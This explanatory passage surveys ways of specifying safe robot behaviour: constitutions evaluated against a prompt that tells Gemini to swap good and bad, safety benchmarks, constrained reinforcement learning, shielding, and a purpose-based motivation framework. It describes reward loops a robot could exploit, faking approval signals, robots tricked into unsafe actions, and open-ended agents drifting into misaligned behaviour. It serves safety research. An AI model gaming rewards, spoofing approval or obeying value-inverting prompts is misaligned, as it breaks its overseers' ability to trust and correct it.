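Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. To imitate a model that someone has tampered with, they repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. The table shows the model's percentage agreement with people. Guessing would score about 50.

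| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal model | Model told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6 | 63.4 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

The paper's main figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the last row. For a normal model, the best-ranked constitution added only 4.1 points. Even this comparison favours the constitution, because the researchers asked the model without one whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it broke a rule. That constitution was also the best of 339 on the same test, so part of its lead may be luck. A constitution consisting only of "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, which suggests that most of the agreement came from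 the model's own judgement.

The case for detailed rules is stronger when the model's judgement can't be trusted. "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a model that has swapped good and bad, whereas "do no harm" depends on what the model considers harmful. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body. In a small trial with seven dangerous commands to a self-driving robot, such as driving into a pedestrian, a second check using some of the constitutions caught all seven. A check without a constitution also caught all seven when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned against tricks.

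The researchers consider a main advantage of constitutions to be that people can read and edit them. That is hard to do with their top-ranked one, which is as long as a short novel. A 32-rule constitution of about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3 per cent over the two tests and seems the more sensible choice.

### Vague words and conflicting rules

In a live demonstration, the model correctly objected to cutting a hand with a knife. It also objected to cutting a banana, because a rule protected fragile items. A robot that applied this rule strictly could not handle produce. The model also rejected cutting an egg, on the grounds that this would harm a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral question on which people disagree.

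AutoRT's rules had the same weakness. They excluded tasks involving living things or electrical objects, yet the filter's prompt included watering a plant and putting beans into a coffee grinder as worked examples of acceptable tasks. People would probably accept both tasks, but only because they know which plants and machines the rule was meant for.

Rules can conflict, as in Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), where a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. Caught between its duties to obey and to protect itself, it runs in circles until a human walks into danger and the law against letting humans come to harm overrides both. A strict ranking avoids this particular deadlock, and AutoRT ranked its three foundational rules, but generated constitutions contain dozens of rules without a complete ranking. Amending can make conflicts worse because the rules drift towards similar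 general statements. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting such conflicts to future work.

Some rules also suit one place but not another. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. This would make most robots useless, but a hospital might want it. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that people should edit the rules for each site. For the shop, this means the shopkeeper has to read all the rules and notice the one about fragile items.

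### Moving pictures and the robot's own limits

A robot has to recognise from what it sees a danger that aberitten sentence such as "a child has a pill in his mouth" would describe for it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. On written scenarios, the three best models recognised the type of injury in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. On generated videos of accidents, accuracy was lower by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40 per cent for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the last moment at which someone could still have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos.

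The models did worst on rules about the robot's own body. In a typical prompt, each arm could carry 10 kg, heavier objects needed both arms, and the robot could lift nothing over 20 kg. The model then had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers included at least one forbidden object. When the prompt described a simple clamp that could not hold an off-balance object, all three leading models chose an unsafe place to grip.

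These models date from September 2025, so newer ones may do better. Extra training also helped. Jindal and colleagues used 200 additional examples to teach a Gemini robotics model to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. The trained model broke the rules less often than any other model they tested. Part of this training was reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. This made the written rule a term in a reward function and required people to mark the forbidden objects.

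Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), introduces a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement gives no scores. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work when the area is clear. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that accepting or refusing a task is too narrow a test, and also covers whether a robot should recover from trouble by itself or hand over to a human. This comes closer to testing what happens after the filter has approved a task.

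### A limit instead of a penalty

A prohibition can also be part of the learning problem itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the designer sets a limit d on the average total cost:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_R is the average total reward of policy π, and J_C is its average total cost.

Suppose a robot carries cups across a room. A fast route earns 10 points and breaks one cup, while a slow route earns 7 and breaks none. With a penalty of 2 points per broken cup, the fast route still scores higher, 8 to 7. With a limit of 0.1 broken cups per trip, the robot can't always take the fast route, however many points that route earns. The designer then has to decide how much breakage is tolerable instead of how many points a cup is worth.

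However, the limit applies to the average. A robot that takes the fast route on one trip in ten breaks an average of 0.1 cups per trip and earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 points, more than the 7 it would earn by never taking that route. This is the best policy within the limit, even though it still breaks cups. Only a limit of 0 rules out the fast route entirely, and no policy can meet that limit if every route carries some risk.

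Many algorithms solve the constrained problem by finding the right penalty automatically. They give the cost a price λ and adjust it after each update of the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Let η be 0.5 and let λ start at 0. While the robot takes the fast route, each update adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 to the price. After seven updates the price is 3.15, the fast route is worth only 6.85, and the robot switches to the slow one. The price then falls by 0.05 per update until it drops below 3 and the fast route pays again. In the long run the robot takes the fast route in about one update out of ten, which is exactly what the limit allows.

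Even if each update used only one trip, the robot would break seven cups before it first changed its route, and real training uses many more trips. The robot learns to avoid breaking cups by breaking them, which is tolerable for cups but not for injuries. Constrained policy optimisation showed another weakness in the coffee-mug experiments, where violations jumped when the task changed.

Rare harm is also difficult to measure. If nobody gets hurt in n nights, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3/n per night. To confirm that the risk is below one injury in 10,000 nights, the shopkeeper would need about 30,000 nights without an injury, or 82 years.

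### Blocking an action before it happens

Shielding prevents some harm, starting with the robot's first attempt. A shield is a program that sits between the policy and the motors. Before each action, it calculates whether the robot could still avoid every forbidden state afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield replaces it with a safe one, such as braking. Designers can state the requirement to avoid forbidden states as an "always" formula.

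For example, a robot might move towards a customer at 1 metre per second, need 0.1 seconds to react and slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It would travel 0.1 metres before it started braking and another 0.25 metres before it stopped, taking 0.6 seconds in all. A customer walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second would cover 0.9 metres in that time, so the shield must trigger braking while they are at least 1.25 metres apart. If the robot moved at half the speed, 0.64 metres would be enough.

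The calculation doesn't require a good policy or a reward, so it works even before the robot has learned anything. But the guarantee holds only if someone supplies the correct braking figures and the correct maximum speed at which people walk, and the sensors detect every person. Even then, a customer can walk into a robot that has already stopped, and a humanoid that suddenly stops may fall on someone.

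A cautious shield also has drawbacks. In a narrow shop, customers may always be closer than the safe distance, so the robot would hardly move. The robot may fail to learn caution, because it never experiences the consequences of the actions the shield blocks. Unless the designer penalizes attempts at these actions, the policy may keep choosing them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

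Bruised pears are harder for a shield to prevent than collisions, because it would need a pressure limit for each stage of ripeness. The shopkeeper could let the robot learn these limits on unsold fruit. The limits for people have to come from outside the robot's experience. Jindal and colleagues mention one source, ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification with early guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside humans.

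## Purposes that hold in any domain: the proposal of Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues

A shield could stop the fruit robot from hitting a customer on its first night, but it wouldn't lead the robot to practise with pears rather than the till. Baldassarre and colleagues want a single way to state what a robot should do, learn and avoid. They propose the purpose, a statement of intent that stays the same whatever shop the robot works in and whatever body it has.

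They proposed the framework in 2024 and have revised it since. It is a theory of how to organise a robot's motivation. It includes no new learning algorithm, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The framework came out of PILLAR-Robots, an EU-funded project. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project aims for level 5 of the EU's nine technology readiness levels, at which developers have validated a technology in a relevant environment. The page *PILLAR-Robots* by ISTC-CNR, an Italian research institute, lists three fields for the project's demonstrations: farming and food, educational entertainment, and unstructured industrial or retail settings.

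### Three levels

At the human level, a purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, in that person's own terms. An example is "fruit sorted into different containers", which doesn't specify a particular fruit, container or robot. The person can also picture how this would look in a particular shop, and Baldassarre and colleagues call that picture the user-goal.

A robot purpose is the robot's internal counterpart of a human purpose. It is called a need if the designer hardwired it and a mission if the robot acquired it after deployment. A robot goal is the set of observations that would fulfil the robot purpose in one domain.

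The domain level consists of physical facts. A state-goal is the set of states of the shop that fulfil the purpose, regardless of who observes them.

| Level | In any domain | In one shop | In another shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human purpose: fruit sorted into different containers | User-goal: the sight of apples in a pot and pears on a plate | User-goal: the sight of bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case |
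| Robot | Mission: the robot's version of the same purpose | Robot goal: sensor readings that show this | Robot goal: sensor readings that show this |
| Domain | – | State-goal: where the apples and pears really are | State-goal: where the bananas and pineapples really are |

Besides a charged battery, a robot may need intact wheels, a set of fruit pictures to train its own image classifier, or the attention of museum visitors. An obstacle-avoidance reflex also counts as a need, as do learning algorithms that the robot can't modify. Baldassarre and colleagues include ethical limits among needs too, which makes sense because a hardwired limit doesn't depend on the robot understanding its user. Missions are more flexible, but a robot can acquire them only if some need or built-in mechanism first makes it pay attention to people.

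### From a purpose to a goal

The formulas describe the shopkeeper, the robot and the shop from the viewpoint of a researcher who could observe all three at once. They start with a purpose space P, which holds the measurements a person uses to judge one purpose. For "some apples in a basket on the table", these could be the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table.

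For sorting, one number might be enough: the share of the fruit that lies in a container with only its own kind. A utility function u says how desirable each value is. Suppose the shopkeeper gives 1 to a share of 1, 0.5 to a share between 0.9 and 1, and 0 to anything lower. (These figures are invented.) The purpose is the set of points p whose utility is not zero:

P* = {p in P : u(p) ≠ 0}

Here P* contains every share from 0.9 to 1. Two functions connect it to the shop. One, f, turns a state s of the shop into what the shopkeeper observes, q. The other, g, turns q into a point in the purpose space. For domain d this gives

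user-goal: Q_d = {q : g(q) is in P*}

state-goal: S_d = {s : f(s) is in Q_d}

If the first shop has ten apples and ten pears, and everything is in place except one pear on the table, the share is 0.95 and the state belongs to the goal. If the second shop has three bananas and one pineapple, and the robot leaves out a banana, the share is 0.75 and the state does not belong to the goal. The utility function is the same in both shops. Only the functions that compute the share from a view of the shop need to handle particular fruits.

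The framework allows f to be random, so the same shop can look different from one moment to the next, but the formula for the state-goal treats each state as having one fixed appearance. It is therefore unclear whether the state-goal includes a state that looks sorted nine times out of ten.

The robot has its own observations o and its own mission space M. Its measurement m might be the percentage of fruit that its camera program counts as sorted. An alignment function h links m to the shopkeeper's measurement, and a function k turns observations into values of m:

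mission: M* = {m in M : h(m) is in P*}

utility of a mission point: u_M(m) = u(h(m))

robot goal: O_d = {o : k(o) is in M*}

If h divides by 100, then m = 95 corresponds to a share of 0.95 and has the same utility, 0.5. For a need, the designer writes the utility function directly.

By this definition a mission cannot be wrong, because it contains exactly the points that match the human purpose. But the robot has no access to h, which maps to a purpose in the shopkeeper's mind. In practice the robot has an estimate of the mission, and the formula specifies what that estimate should match.

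Avoidance purposes use negative utility. "Do not bruise fruit" could give a utility of −1 to any state with bruised fruit and 0 to the rest. The 2024 definition of a goal includes every point with nonzero utility. The "goal" of this purpose would therefore be the set of states with bruised fruit, and a robot rewarded for reaching its goals would try to bruise some. Baldassarre and colleagues avoid this in their scenario, where the robot stores only states with positive utility as goals. However, the robot then has no goal for an avoidance purpose, so something else has to enforce that purpose.

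### When robot and shopkeeper mean the same states

The shopkeeper sees colours and feels how ripe a pear is, while the robot has camera pixels and joint angles. Their observations never match, but both come from the same shop. Baldassarre and colleagues call it triangular alignment when the human purpose and the robot purpose correspond to the same state-goal in each domain.

The words "in each domain" matter because the robot's goal can match the shopkeeper's in one shop but not in another. Suppose the camera program can't tell quinces from pears. In a shop without quinces, the robot and the shopkeeper accept the same states. If a shop does stock quinces, a crate that mixes them with pears meets the robot's goal but not the shopkeeper's. Testing in the first shop could not have revealed this difference.

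Partial alignment can also be useful. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap, perhaps giving more weight to high-utility states. A December 2025 revision adds formal conditions for alignment, with proofs.

A single overlap figure could be misleading, though. Suppose the shopkeeper would accept eight arrangements of fruit. Robot A accepts six of them and nothing else. Robot B accepts all eight, plus two that mix pears with quinces. If the overlap is the number of arrangements that both the robot and the shopkeeper accept, divided by the number that at least one of them accepts, A scores 6/8 = 0.75 and B scores 8/10 = 0.8. B scores higher even though it sometimes finishes with a wrong arrangement, which A never does.

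### What free practice should achieve

Baldassarre and colleagues write the aim of open-ended learning, which is to do well on randomly drawn goals after free practice, as

θ* = argmax_θ E_{g ~ τ} [ E_{π(a | s, g, θ)} R(g) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the robot's controller, and τ is the distribution of goals g that a user might set. The policy π chooses action a from state s and goal g, R(g) is the total reward for that goal, and each E is an average. The best θ gives the highest average performance over these goals.

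This formula favours a generalist. Suppose robots in a shop can be given any of 100 equally likely goals, ten of which involve fruit. Robot A succeeds at every goal in 30 per cent of attempts. Robot B succeeds at the fruit goals in 90 per cent of attempts and at the others in 10 per cent. A averages 30 per cent and B only 18. But if the shopkeeper asks only for fruit, A averages 30 per cent and B 90. A purpose gives the robot information about which goals to expect, without naming the tasks. The same group has since tested this idea in simulation.

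The framework also has a formula for each of the two things a user may want from a purpose, a robot that reliably reaches one of its states or a robot that masters them all:

one is enough: θ* = argmax_θ max R(o), over all o in O_d

master them all: θ* = argmax_θ ∫ R(o) do / ∫ do, with both integrals over O_d

R(o) is now the robot's competence, for example its chance of producing observation o within a limited time. Baldassarre and colleagues compare the first aim to ordinary reinforcement learning and the second to open-ended learning. The second aim is in effect the open-ended objective restricted to goals that fulfil the purpose.

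They also express both wishes as threshold conditions. The user is satisfied if the robot's competence exceeds the threshold for at least one state in the first case, and for every state in the second. The average doesn't quite match the second condition. Suppose there are ten arrangements and the threshold is 0.6. A robot that manages each arrangement with probability 0.7 meets the condition and averages 0.7. A robot that manages nine with probability 0.95 but never manages the tenth fails the condition, yet it averages 0.855 and so scores higher on the objective. Maximising the lowest competence would match the condition better, although a single impossible arrangement would then keep the score at zero whatever else the robot learned.

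The average also gives every observation equal weight, which may not match what the user cares about. If pears in a deep crate can look different to the camera in 1,000 ways and pears on a tray in 100, the crate counts ten times as much as the tray, even though the shopkeeper may care about both equally. To correct this, somebody would have to decide which differences between observations matter.

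### Alignment, grounding and competence

A 2025 revision divides the designer's work into four problems. Alignment means giving the robot the right purposes, and arbitration means choosing among them when they compete. Grounding turns a purpose into goals in a particular domain, and competence is the ability to reach those goals.

The most direct alignment strategy is to hardwire a purpose as a need, but the designer must then know the purpose before the robot leaves the factory. Otherwise, the robot can infer a mission from examples of states that fulfil it. The shopkeeper might show the robot red apples in a pot and green pears on a plate. That example fits "sort by kind", "sort by colour" and "put round things in deep containers". A second example with green apples would rule out sorting by colour, so examples from varied domains are more informative than repeated ones from the same shop.

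A user can also approve results as they happen. In one of Baldassarre and colleagues' examples, the robot has a sound receiver and the user says "Robot: well done!" when the robot has fulfilled the purpose. The robot gradually learns which states earn approval. As with any detector, the designer has to make sure that the robot can't get the same signal in other ways, for instance from a recording.

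The remaining strategy is to use the same representation for the human purpose and the mission. Baldassarre and colleagues think natural language may be the only existing example. The shopkeeper's sentence then serves as the robot's mission without translation. However, they point out that two parties can ground the same sentence differently, because language is ambiguous and partly subjective. The disagreement about quinces would remain even if both stored the words "pears in the pear crate".

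For grounding, they sketch a procedure in which a vision program picks out the objects in the camera's view and checks whether any are relevant to the mission. If the robot finds two apples, two pears and two containers, it generates an imagined arrangement that fulfils the mission, with the apples in one container and the pears in the other, and this becomes a robot goal. The mission can also direct the robot's attention, for example by turning the camera towards fruit and containers first, which should help the robot find goals and learn to handle relevant objects.

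With three kinds of fruit and only two containers, no arrangement keeps each kind separate. The purpose still makes sense, but its goal in that domain is an empty set. A robot that doesn't check for this may keep trying, or settle for a mixed container without telling anyone. The shopkeeper would probably prefer to be asked whether to fetch another crate.

Existing learning methods address the competence part most directly. The robot can practise a goal by reinforcement learning, or use a model of its surroundings to plan how to reach it. It may also split a compound goal into parts to learn separately, such as filling one container at a time. Intrinsic motivation still has a role, because the robot can measure where its competence is improving and practise there.

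The 2024 version also considers several robots that share one human purpose. This case is simple if each robot builds its own part of a structure. If the robots must cooperate, each may need a different mission that covers one aspect of the purpose. The alignment problem then applies to all the missions together.

### Arbitration: the robot that visited people and ran flat

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate arbitration with the imagined robot that visits people but must also recharge. In the 2024 version, it moves between two grid-like domains, each with a person and a battery charger. It has a social need, an energy need and an empty mission, and makes 16 trips.

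The robot gets a social utility of 1 when a person smiles at it by day, and 0 when it finds a person asleep at night. When it touches the charger, it gets an energy utility of 1 minus its battery level, so a battery at 0.3 gives 0.7. After eight trips, the robot looks for regularities in its records and learns that the value of a visit depends on the time of day and the value of recharging depends on the battery level. The user then adds a mission to visit people by day, which is worth another 1 for each daytime visit.

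The user can't see how the mission combines with what the designer built in. A daytime visit now earns 2, because the social need already rewarded it. The energy need has a less obvious flaw. If the robot always charges fully and adds up its utility each time it docks, its total equals the energy it has taken in. A robot that drives in circles all day scores higher than one that stays put, because it uses more energy and recharges more. The utility looks sensible for any single visit to the charger, as the scores in Hungry-Thirsty did for any single step.

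When several purposes compete, the robot needs a rule for comparing them. Let w_i be the priority of purpose i and u_i its utility for the option in question. A weighted sum values a whole plan by everything it achieves:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

A softmax rule instead chooses one purpose to pursue, with probability

P(i) = e^(βw_iu_i) / (e^(βw₁u₁) + e^(βw₂u₂) + …)

A higher β makes the choice favour the largest product more strongly. In the 2025 revision, recharging has a priority of 2, and the user fixes the problem by lowering the priority of daytime visits from 10 to 5.

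As an illustration, suppose that a visit has a utility of 1, that recharging a nearly empty battery has a utility of 0.9, and that β is 1. The products are then 10 and 1.8, so the robot chooses to recharge about 0.03 per cent of the time. With the lower priority, the products are 5 and 1.8, and the chance rises to about 4 per cent. If the robot decided once a minute and nothing else changed, it would take on average about two and a half days to choose the charger under the original priority, and about 25 minutes under the new one. This is a large improvement, but the battery may still run out before the robot chooses to recharge.

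The result also depends on the scale of the utilities:

| Priority of visits | Priority of recharging | Utilities of visiting and recharging | Chance of recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 and 0.9 | 4% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 and 9 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.09 | 42% |

The last three rows have the same priorities and the same ratio between the utilities. Lowering the priority of visits from 10 to 5 would almost eliminate the problem on one scale and not change it at all on another. With utilities of 1 and 0.9, the priority of visits would have to fall to 1.8 before the robot chose the charger half the time.

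Baldassarre and colleagues recommend changing the priorities, not the utility functions, when circumstances change. A utility function ranks the results within one purpose, and priorities compare purposes. For instance, a safety need could get a higher priority while children or animals are around. This division is sensible, but because the robot multiplies utility by priority, it works only if all utilities use a common range, such as 0 to 1. Their 2024 scenario gives a night-time visit a utility of −10, which is outside that range.

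In the 2025 revision, visits have a priority of zero at night. The robot has no reason to approach a sleeping person or to keep away from one, and its route to the charger may lead past the bed. To prevent this, the user has to add an avoidance purpose. With the 2024 figures, recharging at night adds 1 and passing the sleeper subtracts 10, for a total of −9. A route around the bed scores 1, so the robot should take it. If there is no such route, staying where it is scores 0, and a robot that maximises the sum will let its battery run down.

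The softmax rule suits avoidance purposes poorly because it selects one purpose at a time, and the robot must avoid the sleeper while doing other things. Once the rule has selected recharging, nothing in it makes the robot take the bed into account. The weighted sum handles this case better, but enough reward from other purposes can still outweigh a violation.

Under the strict ranking that Baldassarre and colleagues suggest for safety, the robot must raise the utility of its highest-ranked purpose above a threshold before it turns to the next. This would seem to solve the battery problem without weights, but not with the energy need as defined in 2024. That need has positive utility only while the robot touches the charger with a partly empty battery. A full battery has a utility of 0, so a robot that first had to reach a utility of, say, 0.8 would never be free to visit anyone. The designer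 would have to define the need by the battery level itself.

Priorities can also be set automatically rather than by a user. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) used a simple evolutionary method to adjust several drives, which are numbers that measure how urgent the robot's unsatisfied needs are. They tested it on a real Baxter robot in changing situations. The method searched for the best long-term operation, so the designers didn't have to choose every balance by hand, but they still had to decide what counted as operating well.

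### Do purposes replace rewards?

A purpose comes with a utility function. The designer writes its values for a need, while for a mission the robot gets them from the user or learns them. To acquire a skill, the robot can then turn each goal into a "pseudo-reward" of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward.

*Open-Ended Learning*, a 2018 framework that Duro co-authored, already gave the robot part of this job. It separates the reward a robot observes from the reward function it needs for learning. The robot may not know which state earned the reward and has to work that out. If the shopkeeper says "well done" just after the robot has placed the last pear and closed a drawer, the robot must discover that the praise was for placing the pear.

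Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish utilities from rewards. A utility function usually values a single observed state, while a reward function can value changes and the actions that caused them. A goal also describes the desired result, and the robot can use this description to plan or to divide the goal into parts. From a reward of 1, the robot can learn only that it has succeeded.

This reply is persuasive about planning, because a robot with a good model of the shop could work backwards from the picture of a sorted crate and might not need a reward at all. It is less persuasive about the numbers, which can cause known problems when the robot uses them to learn by trial and error. For example, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 whenever the robot moves to a goal state of higher utility. With the shopkeeper's figures, putting the last pear in its container raises the utility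 from 0.5 to 1 and earns that reward. Taking the pear out again carries no penalty, so the robot can keep earning the reward by removing and replacing the pear until the attempt ends. The potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues avoid such loops by penalising the step back.

Valuing single states also ignores how the robot reached them. A crate of sorted pears has the same utility whether the robot laid them in gently or dropped them from a height, unless the damage shows. A designer could add a measurement to the state, such as the greatest force so far, much as SPECTRL stores the drone's lowest fuel level. But the designer would have to anticipate the problem, which is also the main difficulty in writing a reward.

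The framework leaves out purposes that consist of maintaining a state or keeping a process going. Keeping the shop cool overnight isn't complete when the temperature first reaches the right value, and stirring a pot has no final state. Prohibitions are similar, since the robot has to respect them at every moment. Temporal logic covers such cases with the operator "always".

Purposes do reduce how often people have to write the numbers. A conventional designer may need a new reward for each shop. In the framework, one utility function for "sorted fruit" works for all the shops, and the robot derives a separate reward in each. This would save designers considerable work if the robot could ground the purpose correctly by itself.

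### How far a purpose is independent of its domain

The claim that a purpose can be independent of the domain is strongest for purposes that name a result, such as sorted fruit. Such a purpose can stay the same when the robot's actions change. An arm with a suction cup has to move differently from one with a gripper, but both should put the pears in the same crate. Abel and colleagues found tasks for which no single reward was correct in every environment, but those tasks specified which behaviour was acceptable, and the effects of the robot's actions differed between environments.

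The functions that link observations to the purpose must change with each domain, because the robot needs to recognise what counts as fruit, a container and a kind there. They have the same role as the detectors in a logical formula. The framework correctly separates them from the purpose, so that an engineer can improve one without rewriting the other, but most of the domain-specific difficulty remains in these functions.

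Prohibitions are harder to keep independent of the domain. "Do not break things" is a good rule around melons on a shelf, but a customer may want a melon cut in half, and a robot that cracks walnuts has to break the shells. Adding exceptions to the purpose, or changing its priority in different places, requires someone to consider the domain. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that people can trick robots controlled by AI models into unsafe actions, so these robots need several layers of safeguards that take the context into account. A purpose such as "do not hurt people" could be one of those layers, but a robot in a crowded shop would still need information about that shop to decide which movements would hurt someone.

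### Robots that keep changing

A purpose narrows what an open-ended robot learns, but the robot keeps learning without a fixed end. Ivaxi Sheth and four co-authors object to deploying systems of this kind before safety research has caught up. In *Position* (2026), which concerns open-ended AI agents in general, they warn that such agents become less predictable, may develop misaligned behaviour that nobody designed, and are hard to control once they move beyond their designers' assumptions. They doubt that existing safety frameworks are enough, because most deal with static models or fixed tasks.

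These concerns apply to several parts of the purpose framework, which allows a robot to create its own missions to serve other needs or missions. A robot with the mission of sorting fruit might create another one of keeping the table clear, and then move a customer's bag. The table would be clear and the fruit sorted, so the robot would detect no problem with either mission. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that creating such missions would require a powerful and flexible algorithm, since the robot would also have to invent the spaces for representing them.

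A mission can stop matching its human purpose even if the mission never changes. The robot keeps training the camera program that decides whether fruit counts as sorted, so a state that met the robot's goal in March may not meet it in June. Triangular alignment describes a relation at one moment, so a test at delivery can't guarantee that the alignment will last.

The position paper therefore calls for ways to evaluate risks that emerge during long autonomous exploration and to monitor whether systems stay aligned as they grow, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*. For the fruit robot, monitoring could mean showing the shopkeeper pictures of states that the robot now accepts as sorted and asking whether she agrees. This would catch the mixed crate of pears and quinces but would be less likely to catch the moved bag, which would be visible only if the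 pictures showed the floor as well as the fruit.

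## A purpose used to focus a robot's exploration

In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre tested one part of the purpose framework in simulation by asking whether a sentence about what to learn can change what a robot practises when nobody is giving it tasks. They told a robot arm to "learn to manipulate blue objects", let it practise alone, and then set it tasks it had not known about while practising.

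### Curiosity without a focus

A curious robot can spend its limited practice time on things its user doesn't need, and its own body can distract it more than irrelevant objects do. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) let a real arm explore two toy kitchens. They found that LEXA, an earlier curiosity-driven system, concentrated on learning to predict the arm, which filled much of the camera image. When LEXA practised near a knife, it never picked the knife up.

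Undirected curiosity can still teach a robot a good deal. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 internal learning signals by how well they prepared a system for later tasks. Signals based on curiosity did best overall. On 25 tasks in controlling simulated bodies, several signals prepared the system about as well as training on the tasks themselves. In a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, the best signal reached only 51 per cent of that level. The game offers far more to explore, although it also differs in other ways, such as using images instead of joint readings.

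### LEXA: an explorer and an achiever

Cartoni and colleagues built their robot on LEXA, which Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) had introduced in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. LEXA has three main parts:

- The world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the model state, and predicts how an action will change it. The robot can use these predictions to try out actions in imagination.
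- The explorer is a policy that looks for situations the robot can't yet predict.
- The achiever is a goal-conditioned policy. It receives an image and tries to bring about the situation in it.

The explorer's reward comes from an ensemble, a group of small networks that each predict the next model state. They start with different random weights, so their predictions differ most where they have had little training. The reward is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the N numbers in the state:

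r = (1/N) × Σₙ Varₖ[fₖ(s)ₙ]

Here fₖ(s)ₙ is network k's prediction of the nth number. Suppose there are three networks and the state consists of a cube's position and the elbow's angle. The networks predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the cube, which have a variance of 0.06, and all predict 0.4 for the elbow, so the variance there is 0. The reward is then 0.03. Once the robot has pushed the cube often enough for all three networks to predict 0.5, the reward is 0, which encourages the explorer to try something else.

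This also helps with the noisy TV problem. With enough training, the networks should all predict the same average grey for the static, so their predictions agree and the robot no longer gets a reward for watching the screen.

The achiever practises reaching goals, which are images from the robot's memory, and its reward rises as it gets closer to the goal. Comparing the current state with the goal directly puts too much weight on the arm, which is easy to move into place. LEXA can instead train a network to estimate how many time steps separate two images. Moving a block takes many more steps than moving the arm, so the block counts for more. In a simulated test with two blocks and two bins, LEXA succeeded at 69 per cent of the goals with the step estimate and 46 per cent with the direct comparison. With the step estimate, it was the only method tested that made progress on every goal, including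 those that required moving both blocks.

### From a spoken sentence to a reward

Cartoni and colleagues added several components that turn the user's sentence into a bias on exploration:

1. A speech-recognition program converts "learn to manipulate blue objects" into text.
2. An object detector, which the researchers trained on images from the simulation, lists the objects in the scene and their positions.
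3. A language model, LLaVA, receives the sentence and the list, and returns the objects that matter for the purpose. Here that is the blue cube.
4. The arm starts near that cube.
5. The explorer practises with a reward that has three equally weighted parts.

Leaving out the common weight, the reward at each step is

r = disagreement + near + lifted.

"Near" is 1 if the gripper is within 15 cm of the cube, and "lifted" is 1 if the cube is at least 5 cm above its starting height. Each is otherwise 0. Two additions to the world model learn to predict these conditions, so the explorer can also receive the rewards in experience simulated by the world model.

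The three rewards can have equal weights without having equal influence. If the disagreement is 0.03, as in the example, staying near the cube earns 1.03 and holding it up earns 2.03, so the curiosity reward hardly matters. It also shrinks as the predictions improve, while the other two rewards stay the same. The paper doesn't give the typical size of the disagreement, so the real balance may be different. But an explorer with such a reward could end up holding the cube in the air, as the Lego arm did with its brick.

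That would do less harm here, because the explorer only gathers experience. The achiever, which carries out the user's tasks, gets no reward for being near the cube or lifting it. The purpose influences the achiever indirectly, by filling the robot's memory with images of the blue cube in different places.

### Three cubes, two boxes and 24 goals

The simulated arm stood in the middle of a table with three cubes (red, green and blue) and two boxes. After training the arm, the researchers tested it on 24 goals, each given as an image.

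| Type of goal | Number | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | 6 | The joints are close to their target positions |
| Reaching | 2 | The arm reaches the blue or the green cube |
| Pushing | 8 | The cube is within 15 cm of its target |
| Picking up and placing | 8 | The cube is in the correct box |

The experiments tested two purposes, one for blue objects and one for green. Nine goals involved the blue cube and nine involved the green one. No goal involved the red cube, which was only a distraction. Each condition had three training runs, except ordinary LEXA, which had nine.

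The other comparison was with ALAN, a system that removes the robot from the camera images, rewards changes in what remains, and adds a reward for uncertainty about those changes. An object detector helps it start near something it can handle. ALAN's code was not available, so Cartoni and colleagues wrote their own version on top of LEXA.

The robot with a purpose did better than the other two robots at reaching, pushing and placing the relevant cube. It was also the only one that learned to pick up a cube and place it in a box. It did somewhat worse with the other cube. All the robots did about equally well on postures, with the version of ALAN slightly behind. The explorer's reward didn't include boxes or target positions, so the robot had learned more than the two behaviours it was rewarded for.

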